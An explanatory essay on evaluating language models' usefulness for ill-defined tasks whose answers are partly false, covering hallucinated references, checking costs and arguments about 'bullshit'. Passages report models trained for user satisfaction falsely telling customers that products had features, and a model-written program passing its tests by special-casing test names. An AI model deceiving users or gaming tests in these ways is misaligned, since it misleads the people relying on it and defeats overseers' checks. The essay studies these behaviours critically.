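# Evaluating how useful language models are on ill-defined tasks when their output is partly unreliable

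## What are ill-defined tasks and partly unreliable answers?

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to requests. Developers usually test them on questions with a ground truth (an agreed correct answer), such as arithmetic problems and questions about capital cities. But people also ask models to suggest project ideas, outline an unfamiliar field or criticise a plan, and these requests have no ground truth. The replies often mix good suggestions with false statements. To find out whether such replies help anyone, researchers have graded them against checklists, asked people which of two replies they prefer, tried out ideas that models suggested, and compared people working with and without a model. All of these methods depend on what counts as an ill-defined task and what it means for a partly false answer to be useful.

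### Ill-defined tasks

The concept comes from early research on artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, noted that people define an ill-structured problem mainly by what it lacks, so he began by listing six characteristics of a well-structured one. The first is a "definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way of applying it. The next three are that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between; the possible moves from one state to another; and anything it might learn along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the description must predict the effects of those actions with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this must take only a practical amount of computation and search.

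Simon's main example of a problem without these characteristics is designing a house. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, which leaves most of the goal open. The architect thinks of further requirements during the work. Thinking about the heating system, for instance, leads the architect to ask how cold the winters get. The standard for a good design therefore develops along with the design. The drawings also don't fully predict how the building will turn out. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably didn't design them to.

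Simon drew no sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. In his view, most problems in the world are ill-structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He also thought that how much structure a problem has depends partly on the solver's knowledge and computing power. A test question with an answer key is therefore often an ill-structured problem that someone has already prepared, and that preparation may be the part a user most wanted help with.

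Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to current systems. They call a task ill-defined when its "goals, constraints, or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous, or inherently subjective", so judging whether an answer succeeds takes interpretation. They examine tests of instruction-following and diagram-drawing and ask whether anyone can grade the results reliably, whereas Simon asked whether a machine could solve such problems.

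### Many answers, unclear standards and difficult checks

Descriptions of ill-defined tasks tend to conflate three properties that can each occur alone: having many acceptable answers, having an unclear standard, and being hard to check.

A task with many acceptable answers can still be easy to check. If a website requires a password of at least twelve characters including a digit, an enormous number of strings will do, and the website can check any of them instantly. Proving a theorem in formal logic, which Simon considered at length, is a less trivial example. A theorem may have several proofs, and finding even one may take years, but a mechanical proof checker can decide whether a proposed proof is valid.

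A task can also be ill-defined because the standard for judging answers is unclear, even when there are few possible answers. A couple choosing between two paint colours for a hallway can look at both on the wall and may still disagree about whether the hallway should feel bright or warm. Public policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that in a society with many competing values there is "no objective definition of equity". Two residents could agree on every fact about a proposed cut to a bus route and still disagree about whether it is fair.

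Some questions have one correct answer that is hard to find. Everybody agrees on what a leak is, but a homeowner who wants to know whether a pipe behind a wall is leaking may have to open the wall. Simon's example is chess, where the best move is well defined in principle, but there are so many possible continuations that players and programs have to rely on approximate evaluations. In some fields, even experts cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

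Each of these problems needs a different remedy. When many answers are acceptable, the evaluator needs a test that accepts all of them. When the standard is unclear, the evaluator has to decide whose judgement counts. When answers are hard to check, someone has to make the effort to check them or accept the risk of not doing so. A single request can involve all three problems. For example, it is easy to check whether a recommended book exists, but it is unclear what would make it a good first book for a particular reader, and hard to check whether it is one.

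### How fluent text comes to contain false facts

Developers train a language model on large amounts of data instead of writing out the facts and rules it uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns its own strategies during this training, and that these are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes. The model writes a reply by assigning probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, given the request and the text so far. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some products let the model search the web first, but nothing in this procedure compares each finished sentence with a record of the facts. Training favours text that resembles what people have written, and an invented book title can closely resemble a real one. A hallucination is a false statement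 of this sort that a model presents as fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their argument compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by accepting only those statements to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. If the resulting sorter makes many mistakes, the model must also write many false statements. In symbols,

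err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the sorter's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and of plausible but false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data. The two subtracted terms are often small. For any one person there are 364 wrong birthdays and a single right one, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero.

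The sorter's error rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Titles of obscure works pose a similar problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chat systems for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

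Later stages of training remove some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many survive because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy. Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs, while Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline everything else. The disagreement depends partly on whether declining counts as a failure. A system that declined everything outside its database would be of little help to someone who wants project ideas.

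### A reading list from 2022

In 2022 an early user spent about twelve hours testing a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and posted the results on a web forum. When the user asked for reading advice on a specialised topic, the model named four books, two of which did not exist. But all the authors it named were relevant to the topic, and one of them, Barry Field, had written a textbook with very good reviews.

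This is a small example of partly unreliable output, meaning an answer that mixes usable material with false statements and doesn't mark which is which. A reader new to the topic could have found Field's textbook and used the authors' names as search terms. The two invented titles would have wasted some of that reader's time in a library catalogue and done more damage in a bibliography. Nothing in the wording distinguished the real books from the invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the same pattern in later models, which attach real authors' names to fictitious titles in correctly formatted references.

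The same user ran into a harder case when asking the model for the first sentence of Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals*. The model produced a sentence that convincingly imitated Nietzsche's style. The user opened the book and saw within a minute that it was not the first sentence. But tracing the sentence was too much trouble, so the user could not establish whether Nietzsche had written it elsewhere or the model had assembled it from several real sentences.

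One person's trial illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it was, and the model is no longer available. OpenAI shut down the whole InstructGPT family, including this model, on 4 January 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. Newer models have also invented references. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. They then looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes.

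| What the model supplied | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| A real paper, with every checked detail correct | 14.9% |
| A real paper with a working identifier, but a wrong journal, year or author list | 16.0% |
| A real title, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| A title that matches no paper in the indexes | 55.4% |
| No reference, because the model declined | 1.7% |

The pool includes small and old models. Among the five first released in 2026, 35.3% of references were invented, and 31.8% of responses were correct in every detail. The test was probably harder than ordinary use, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself invented and then published, so there was no real reference to recover. Many people also now use models that can search. Even so, the results show that recent models still produce mixed answers from memory.

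### What right-or-wrong marking leaves out

Reducing the table to a single score requires choosing what counts as right. The models score 15% if only a flawless reference counts, and 43% if the paper only has to exist. This choice also changes how models compare with each other. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 was correct in every detail 54.6% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 19.9%. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. A reader who only wants to find the paper can click on the identifier and will hardly notice this error, but someone who pastes the reference into a manuscript copies the error into it.

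The reading list has the same problem. In the basic framework of Kalai and colleagues, a response that contains any falsehood counts as an error, so a list with two invented books scores no better than a list with four. They acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for open-ended requests. Marking each book separately gives the list two out of four, which is better but still misses that the authors named alongside the invented titles were worth looking up. Kalai and colleagues also object that right-or-wrong marking gives no credit to an answer that expresses doubt, leaves out a dubious detail or asks what the user meant. Under that marking, a list that flagged its two doubtful titles would have received the same mark, even though it would have been much safer to use.

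Grading the text more accurately would still not account for the reader. Usefulness is how much better off a person is with the output than without it, after accounting for the effort of prompting the model and checking the answer, and the harm from acting on errors they miss. A specialist would have spotted the invented titles at once, but already knew the authors and so had little to gain. A newcomer had more to gain from the names but was less able to tell which titles were invented. Someone compiling a bibliography to a deadline might have been better off without the list. Usefulness also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. The user who ran the 2022 test wondered whether an ordinary web search would have been a better way to explore the topic.

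Kalai and colleagues describe the same dependence from a technical perspective. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be entirely true but useless, and neither the request nor the reply reveals the mistake. They also note that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect its likely harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the people involved, but they consider such tailored penalties impractical for general tests.

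Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences. The audit found hallucinated references in 0.28% of the 2024 papers and 2.59% of the 2025 papers. Both the authors and the reviewers had missed these references, so readers who tried to look them up had to do the checking.

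## Why might language models suit ill-defined tasks?

The simplest argument for using language models on ill-defined tasks is that users can ignore the bad parts of the output. A list of project ideas, for example, can be useful even if most of the ideas are poor. Other arguments are that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written, that models reproduce the standard points on almost any topic, and that a conversation can reach a correct idea through wrong ones.

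### One good suggestion can repay a poor list

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) treats each idea for a new product as a random draw from a range of possible ideas, of which a few are outstanding, some are dreadful and most fall in between. A company can discard the bad ideas, so its success depends much more on the best idea than on the average. The best idea improves with the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies.

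A simple calculation shows how much spread can matter. If quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is

μ + σ · m_n

where m_n is about 1.54 for ten ideas and 2.51 for a hundred. Ten ideas from a steady source with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 have an expected best of 6.5. Ten ideas from an erratic source with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 have an expected best of 7.1, even though the typical idea is worse.

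The formula assumes that the draws are independent. Terwiesch and colleagues found that a model's ideas resemble one another more than people's ideas do, so a hundred suggestions may contain far fewer than a hundred distinct ones. The argument also assumes that somebody can identify and drop the bad ideas, because a bad idea that a person acts on has a negative value.

### Recognising what one could not have written

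People can often judge things they cannot make, such as novels. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, the philosopher Ethan Landes (2025) describes asking GPT-4o for advice on moral dilemmas as part of a research project. One reply was so apt that Landes exclaimed "oh" and no longer doubted what the right thing to do was. Landes had not thought of the reply's point, but could assess it by ordinary moral reasoning.

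Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* discusses the counterexample that an AI system found to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The counterexample was hard to find among a large number of possibilities but quick to check, because such a result comes with a procedure for confirming it. Landes had no such procedure, only a strong sense of conviction, which well-written bad advice can also produce.

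### The common points on almost any topic

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, explains why a system that predicts words often produces truths. When many texts agree on something, such as the capital of France, the most probable next words are usually accurate. They are less likely to be accurate for rarely mentioned facts, such as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss. An outline of a field should therefore be more reliable than its references, because hundreds of textbooks repeat the main topics while few texts mention an obscure title. A newcomer can use such an outline to learn what everyone else in the field already knows, and an experienced planner can use it to check for omissions.

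Agreement among texts doesn't guarantee truth, though, and early models were weak even on common questions. In *Epistemic Rubber Ducking with Large Language Models* (2023), the designer Maggie Appleton collected test results for GPT-3. Without worked examples in the prompt, it answered about 15% of common web-search questions correctly. It scored 20% on questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, while people scored 94%. These figures are historical, and in a 2026 note Appleton calls the difference between those models and current ones "slightly wild".

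### A flawed exchange can lead to a correct idea

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued in February 2025 that "usefulness isn't only a matter of correctness" (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). Litt pointed out that any resource on a difficult subject, including colleagues and published papers, is wrong or incomplete somewhere. When a colleague asks a question, Litt may offer an intuition that turns out not to make sense, and the two go back and forth until they reach something correct. This can bring out a key point that would be hard to extract from a fifty-page paper. Litt found OpenAI's o3-mini-high useful in a similar way. It had much broader knowledge than a colleague but was "orders of magnitude less useful" than an expert.

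In a 2026 talk, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, Litt describes working on a paper with two co-authors. They had shown that a certain quantity was either 50 or 51, but couldn't determine which after an hour or two of trying, and no model could prove the answer unaided. They then worked through some examples, which suggested a more specific conjecture. When they gave this conjecture to Google's Gemini Deep Think, it returned an essentially correct proof, and the value turned out to be 50. In another trial, Litt raced a model to expand two sketched proofs. Litt finished first, but preferred the model's handling of one step and put it in the paper.

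Many other attempts to improve the first paper failed, producing dozens of pages of incorrect arguments that Litt calls "difficult and unpleasant to sort through". The successful exchanges also depended on someone who could notice when an answer made no sense. A newcomer may accept the first wrong answer instead of questioning it.

Models have become much better at mathematics since Litt's original remark. In a February 2026 challenge, they solved more than half of ten research-level problems within a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In March 2025, Litt had bet that AI tools would not, by 2030, autonomously write papers as good as the best of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as now expecting to lose.

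### Three kinds of task, and a prediction

In December 2022, about a week after the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked which uses could survive a model's errors. On their blog, AI Snake Oil, they listed three kinds of task:

- Tasks where the user can easily check the answer. Their example is debugging, since a programmer can usually confirm a bug once a model has pointed it out. They were less sure about writing new code, because checking it might take longer than writing it by hand.
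- Tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction.
- Tasks for which some of the training data acts as a source of truth. They suggest that models translate well because the web contains many pages in more than one language.

Few ill-defined tasks fit this list neatly. A plan for a community garden, for example, is not fiction, and the user cannot easily check whether it is a good plan. Narayanan and Kapoor expected legitimate uses to remain "relatively circumscribed" unless accuracy improved. They thought it was a bad idea to use the version of ChatGPT available then for education or health questions. They also thought it was far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation.

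This was wrong as a forecast of what people would do. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) samples messages from individual accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% and coding help makes up 4.6%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). About one message in five is a request for information, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). When ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, roughly a quarter of them asked about healthcare each week, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*.

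The claim about legitimate uses is harder to judge. It depended on accuracy not improving, but accuracy has improved. However, having a billion users does not show that the answers leave people better off.

Narayanan restated the position in a May 2025 comment that Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes. An error-prone model is helpful if checking its output is faster than doing the work. It also has many uses where "errors don't matter", such as suggesting or critiquing ideas. Narayanan added that people should work out in advance where a model fits into their work, because those who turn to it on impulse are unlikely to think through the risks.

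The second point supports using language models for ill-defined tasks, but it overstates the case for some of them. An unsuitable name for a café does no harm, since the owner can reject it. But if a critique of the café's business plan includes an invented licensing rule, the owner may spend a morning looking for the rule or change the plan to comply with it.

### How a model fills in what a request leaves out

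People who ask for an agenda for a residents' meeting rarely specify that it should list times and leave room for questions, but models usually supply such details. In *When can a mimic surprise you?* (2022), David Johnston offers a theory of why these details tend to be the ones people expect.

Johnston defines a mimic as a system that learns to predict a sequence of items and then generates new items from its predictions. A language model trained on human writing is approximately a mimic of that writing. A user who has read many agendas can also predict roughly what one will contain. Two ideal learners who see the same data, and who agree on which outcomes are possible, eventually make nearly the same predictions, a mathematical result known as the "merging of opinions". The user's forecast of human agendas then also works as a forecast of the model's agendas, an effect Johnston calls synchronisation.

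A user can estimate how often a model's output will be useful without predicting every word of it. For example, a reader who could never write a novel may still know how often they enjoy fantasy novels, and under suitable assumptions they will enjoy the model's fantasy novels at the same rate. The request can also leave out a lot of detail, because the model and the user fill the gaps from the same kind of text.

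Users usually want something more specific than a typical text, so Johnston next considers how to restrict a mimic to outputs with a chosen feature, such as a positive tone. A developer can do this by further training, with a reward r(x) for each text x and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The training looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward, p is the original model's distribution, KL(π ‖ p) measures how far π has moved from p, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution gives each text a probability proportional to

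p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Suppose the reward is zero for texts with the feature and minus infinity for all others. The exponential is then 1 for texts with the feature and 0 for the rest. Training removes every text without the feature and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining texts unchanged. The result is the original distribution conditioned on the feature, which is what the user would get by collecting human texts with that feature.

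This matters for ill-defined tasks because a developer can often measure only a stand-in for quality. Johnston's example is a reader who knows from experience how likely a book with 4.8 stars is to be good. If a developer could train a mimic to produce 4.8-star books without changing anything else, the reader should find those books good about as often as before.

### Persuasive books about the colour of the sky

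Johnston's argument fails when the target is an effect in the world that depends only partly on the text. In a thought experiment, a developer rewards a model for writing books that persuade a randomly chosen reader of their thesis. Few books in the training data do this, and those that do cover many topics. But whether a reader agrees depends partly on the reader. If the reward for failure is minus infinity, even a small chance of failure excludes a book, so the model ends up writing only books that are certain to succeed, all arguing that the sky is blue.

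This training would remove the sort of success the developer had in mind, such as a book on tax reform that wins over a third of its readers. Milder rewards have milder effects, but the user still has no obvious way to predict them. Ordinary requests involve the same distinction between a feature of the text, such as an essay's persuasive tone, and an effect in the world, such as changing a particular voter's mind.

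The central claim is that developers can train mimics to match a person's expectations in the respects that matter, and that this helps explain why mimics can handle complex problems. Johnston thought the claim was 45% likely to be roughly true, but warned that this figure could "swing wildly at short notice". Johnston also expected the claim almost never to hold in every detail.

One way real models depart from the ideal is by inventing references. Nearly every title in a human reading list exists, so a reader who used human lists to predict the 2022 list would have been right about its authors and format but wrong about half its titles. Johnston allows for this kind of failure by noting that a model may come to match human text faster on some features than on others.

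### Does the argument survive reinforcement learning?

Developers now train many models heavily with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Johnston's result depends on the penalty for drift. Johnston describes an experiment in which Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early model, to write code that compiles (that a computer can translate into a working program). Without the penalty, far more of the programs compiled, but they became much shorter and simpler. Adding the penalty kept the programs closer to their original length, though fewer compiled. Johnston considered this very weak evidence about more advanced systems.

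Training a language model for its effects in the world often means training it to satisfy users. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In a virtual shop, the model acted as an assistant with private data about a product, and a customer wanted a particular feature. When the data did not show whether the product had the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the data showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The models had become less likely to report what their data showed, though estimates of their internal beliefs suggested that they were no more confused about the products than before.

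A customer who expected the assistant to write like an honest shop guide would have been badly misled, which is consistent with Johnston's limit. These models were small and trained with one crude reward, so the percentages cannot be applied to current products. Developers can also reward features that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This avoids rewarding a model for persuading a reader, but the GPT-2 experiment suggests that a checkable reward can still change everything the check does not cover. Knowing what people write is therefore less help in predicting a model heavily trained with rewards than one that only imitates text, and a user also needs experience with that particular model.

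### Plausible wrong ideas

In an April comment on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that language models were of little use in his work. The hardest and most time-consuming part was distinguishing correct ideas from plausible but wrong ones. Kleppmann said models were great at producing plausible but wrong ideas, which he didn't need more of.

People can't always discard bad suggestions easily. As AI Snake Oil recounts, users of the programming forum Stack Overflow posted thousands of incorrect answers from ChatGPT in 2022. The answers were written in the right style, and experts had to vet them before the site could remove them. Within a week, the site banned such answers.

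Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that models are well suited to writing formal proofs that software is correct, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and force the model to try again. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed 20 person-years to prove 8,700 lines of code correct. If models take over that work, the user loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

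The reply works because a machine does the checking. Kleppmann acknowledges that the difficulty then moves to the specification, where someone must decide whether the properties the model proved are the ones people care about. For an ill-defined task, making that decision is most of the work. Litt's experience suggests another reply, that an expert can sometimes turn a wrong idea into a right one by questioning it, but Litt also had to read the dozens of pages that led nowhere. How much Kleppmann's objection matters depends on what a person lacks. Somebody with no ideas for a school project may benefit from ten plausible ones, while a reviewer who already has many plausible proposals does not need more.

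### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the term to ChatGPT in 2022, arguing that developers train language models to produce plausible text. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the same criticism of later training on human preferences, which it argues rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone instead of truth. If this is right, a model's true statements are by-products of training for other qualities, and its confident wording is not evidence that a statement is true.

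Fisher replies that models can bullshit but need not. Since a machine without a mind cannot be indifferent in the human sense, Fisher proposes defining machine bullshit as answering a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing the answer for truth. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of how John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher took this as a sign that the system had begun to check its answers. This definition excludes short stories but can apply to the parts of a project proposal that state facts about costs or earlier work.

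Liang and colleagues turned the charge into a measurement. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the claims of both depend on what they believe. A score near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training for user satisfaction raised the index by 0.285, which supports the complaint about that kind of training. It also shows that indifference to truth comes in degrees and depends on how a developer trains the model.

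Newer models can separate true answers from false ones when instructed to. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models questions with four possible answers. The models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful, and a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time when told to lie. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. This doesn't establish that the models use this ability without such instructions.

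Landes accepts that language models produce bullshit but argues that people can learn from it anyway. A bored gallery visitor might try to sound clever by remarking that the village in a Monet painting shows both stasis and change. A companion then studies the painting and sees that the remark is right. If the visitor later admits to bluffing, it doesn't matter, because the companion no longer relies on the visitor's word. But if a friend bluffs about how long they slept last night, the listener has no similar way to check. Landes concludes that people can responsibly use models for matters within their "epistemic reach", meaning things they could find out for themselves with enough effort, though for a newcomer to a field that may take years of study.

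### Using models for reflection

Appleton suggests a less demanding use of language models, as "epistemic rubber ducks" that ask questions about a person's claims, point out gaps in the evidence and offer ideas that the person is free to ignore. The person supplies the facts and decides what to believe. The term refers to the way programmers sometimes explain a problem aloud to a rubber duck, because putting it into words helps them see the solution.

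Appleton's reason is that partly correct answers are hard to use. If ten answers in a hundred are false and nobody knows which ten, a reader cannot fully trust any of the hundred. One chatbot credited Paul Hockings, a real anthropologist, with a book he never wrote, *Digital Anthropology*. Appleton worried that a reader who confirmed one or two of the true details would assume the rest were true.

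In the 2026 note, Appleton maintains that the core argument still holds despite progress in models. A question such as "What would change your mind?" contains no facts to check, although a question can rest on a false premise. The proposal leaves out much of what newcomers want from a model, because someone who knows nothing about a field has few claims to reflect on. Some of the benefit comes from explaining one's ideas, so explaining them to a toy duck would also provide it.

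## When does checking an answer cost more than it saves?

In most uses of a language model, the user has to confirm facts or judge suggestions, which can take longer than doing the task without the model. Several writers have tried to work out when that happens, and the simplest approach is to count the minutes spent.

### The cost of one good answer

In *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz compares the time a person spends getting a usable answer out of a model with the time the task would take by hand:

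FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P · H)

- W is the time it takes to write one prompt.
- I is the time the model takes to produce one answer.
- C is the time a person spends checking one answer.
- E is the price of one answer, converted into the working time that the same money would buy.
- P is the probability that an answer is good enough for the person to stop prompting.
- H is the average time the task takes without the model.

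The numerator is the time one attempt takes. If one attempt in three succeeds, a person needs three attempts on average, so dividing by P, the probability that an attempt succeeds, gives the average time per success. The model saves time if the ratio is below 1 and wastes time if it is above 1.

Lefkowitz's example is a task that takes 45 minutes by hand. Writing the prompt takes five minutes, the model takes one, checking takes five, and the price of using the model is equivalent to about a second of work. If half the attempts succeed, the task takes 22 minutes on average with the model, about 0.49 of the time it takes by hand. That ratio rises to 0.73 if one attempt in three succeeds, 0.98 if one in four does, and 1.22 if one in five does, which means spending 55 minutes on a 45-minute task. Lefkowitz chose these numbers to favour the model, and five minutes is a short time to check 45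 minutes' work. Even if half the attempts succeed, the model stops saving time once checking takes more than about sixteen and a half minutes per attempt.

Lefkowitz expects people to underestimate C and overestimate P, for much the same reason that gamblers misjudge slot machines. Ten wasted minutes are easy to forget, while a prompt that saves four hours is memorable, even if it came after six hours of failed prompts. People also can't rely on the signs they use to judge colleagues, such as knowing the field's vocabulary, because a model uses the right vocabulary whether or not its answer is right. C should include the time an error takes from everyone it affects. In one of Lefkowitz's scenarios, a junior developer believes a wrong answer and builds on it, and a senior colleague later has to sort out the confusion.

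Lefkowitz argues from known biases and personal observation, does not measure C or P, and acknowledges that the ratio is heavily simplified. The ratio is still a useful reminder to set a time limit before writing the first prompt.

### Giving up after a bad answer

The person in Lefkowitz's example keeps prompting until something works. Orson Peters, in *Why Bad AI Is Here to Stay*, considers someone who asks once and turns to another method if the answer is bad:

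cost = cost of asking + cost of checking + (1 − P) · cost of a bad answer

Here P is the probability that the answer is both correct and relevant, and the cost of a bad answer is the cost of falling back on the other method.

Suppose someone tries the model once and does the task by hand if the answer is bad, with the same numbers as before. The expected time is 33.5 minutes if half the answers are good and 47 minutes if one in five is. Someone who keeps trying the model would spend an average of 22 minutes in the first case and 55 in the second. By both formulas, trying the model saves time on average if one attempt takes less than P · H. Stopping after one attempt therefore gives up some of the time saved when the model is good, but avoids most of the time lost when it is bad. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, combines the two approaches by estimating the time saved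 if experts try several times and then do the work themselves.

### When the work itself matters

The computer scientist William Bowman, in *Against Vibes* (2026), argues that a model's usefulness depends on three factors. The first is how hard the task is to describe in a prompt, compared with doing it directly. The second is how hard the model's result is to check, compared with a result produced directly. The third is whether the person needs only the finished product or also needs to go through the process of making it.

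Bowman once wanted to install a program but couldn't remember its name, so asked a model to "install that x11 fake gui thing". Searching for the name and the right command would have been tedious, but Bowman could recognise the one-line command on sight. In another case, Bowman spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that would translate a grammar notation into Haskell, a programming language. The result passed the tests in the prompts, partly by treating names from those tests as special cases, but was otherwise useless. Bowman was certain that writing the 300 to 400 lines by hand would have taken less time.

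Bowman is also sceptical of models as search engines, arguing that the user has to find credible sources to check an answer, which makes the model's work a waste. This goes too far, because an answer can make a search shorter even if the reader doesn't trust it, as with the authors' names in the 2022 reading list.

The third factor is especially important for ill-defined tasks. Teachers ask students to write programs that already exist because writing them is instructive. Similarly, people often discover what they want while working on a plan, as Simon's architect did. A couple who accept a complete wedding plan from a model may never realise they would prefer a small party. But people can still work through a plan when they use a model. Bowman asked one to draft a policy document and then reworked the draft, as one might with a template.

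### Repairing a failed attempt

The formulas of Lefkowitz and Peters sort answers into successes and failures and throw the failures away. On an ill-defined task, a failed answer may still be worth repairing. Suppose that fixing a bad draft takes 40% as long as doing the task by hand. In the 45-minute example, with only one good answer in five, the expected cost is

11 + 0.8 × 18 = 25.4 minutes

The model now saves almost 20 minutes, whereas it wasted two when the person discarded bad drafts and started again. The 40% is only an illustration. For Bowman's Haskell program, repair might well have taken longer than starting from scratch. A person also has to understand a draft before fixing it. In *Adversarial Communication* (2026), Lefkowitz argues that understanding was always the slow part of programming, and that models merely move it from writing code to reading it.

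The terms of the ratio are also harder to define for these tasks. P requires a standard of success, which the person may not have at the start. Someone new to a field might need months to outline it alone, which makes H very large and the ratio close to zero, even though newcomers are the least able to judge the outline.

### How many suggestions are worth checking?

When a model offers a list of ideas, the user also has to decide how many to examine. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sketches this as a search problem. A person has n ideas of unknown value and can pay a cost c to learn the value of any one of them. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea is worth at least σ, the value that satisfies

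E[(X − σ)⁺] = c

where X is the value of an unchecked idea, and the left-hand side is the average amount by which it exceeds σ, counting zero when it falls short. At that point, another check would cost at least as much as it could be expected to gain.

A long list of ideas is valuable mainly to someone who can check each one with little effort. For example, suppose the ideas' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each check takes 0.02 off the payoff, the person should keep checking until they find an idea worth at least 0.8. Ten ideas are worth 0.79 on average after subtracting the checks, compared with 0.48 for one. If each check takes off 0.32, the person should stop at the first idea worth at least 0.2, and ten ideas are worth 0.20, compared with 0.18 for one.

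Answers to some ill-defined tasks are easy to check. Cunningham's examples include deciding whether a joke is funny or an image looks good, while judging the quality of an academic paper takes much more effort. A café owner can assess fifty possible names in a few minutes, but not fifty business plans.

### Accepting a bad suggestion

Cunningham's formula assumes that a check reveals an idea's true value. In practice, people accept some bad suggestions even after checking them, and the share of bad suggestions they accept is their miss rate.

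The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A model makes ten independent suggestions for a school project, each with a probability of 0.2 of being useful. The chance that at least one is useful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The student reads them in order and takes the first that seems good. If the student would accept every useful suggestion and a share m of the bad ones, the first accepted suggestion is bad with probability

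0.8m / (0.2 + 0.8m)

The numerator is the chance that a suggestion is bad but passes the check, and the denominator is the chance that a suggestion passes, whether good or bad. Dividing them gives the chance that a suggestion that passed is bad, which is 17% if m is 0.05 and 50% if m is 0.25.

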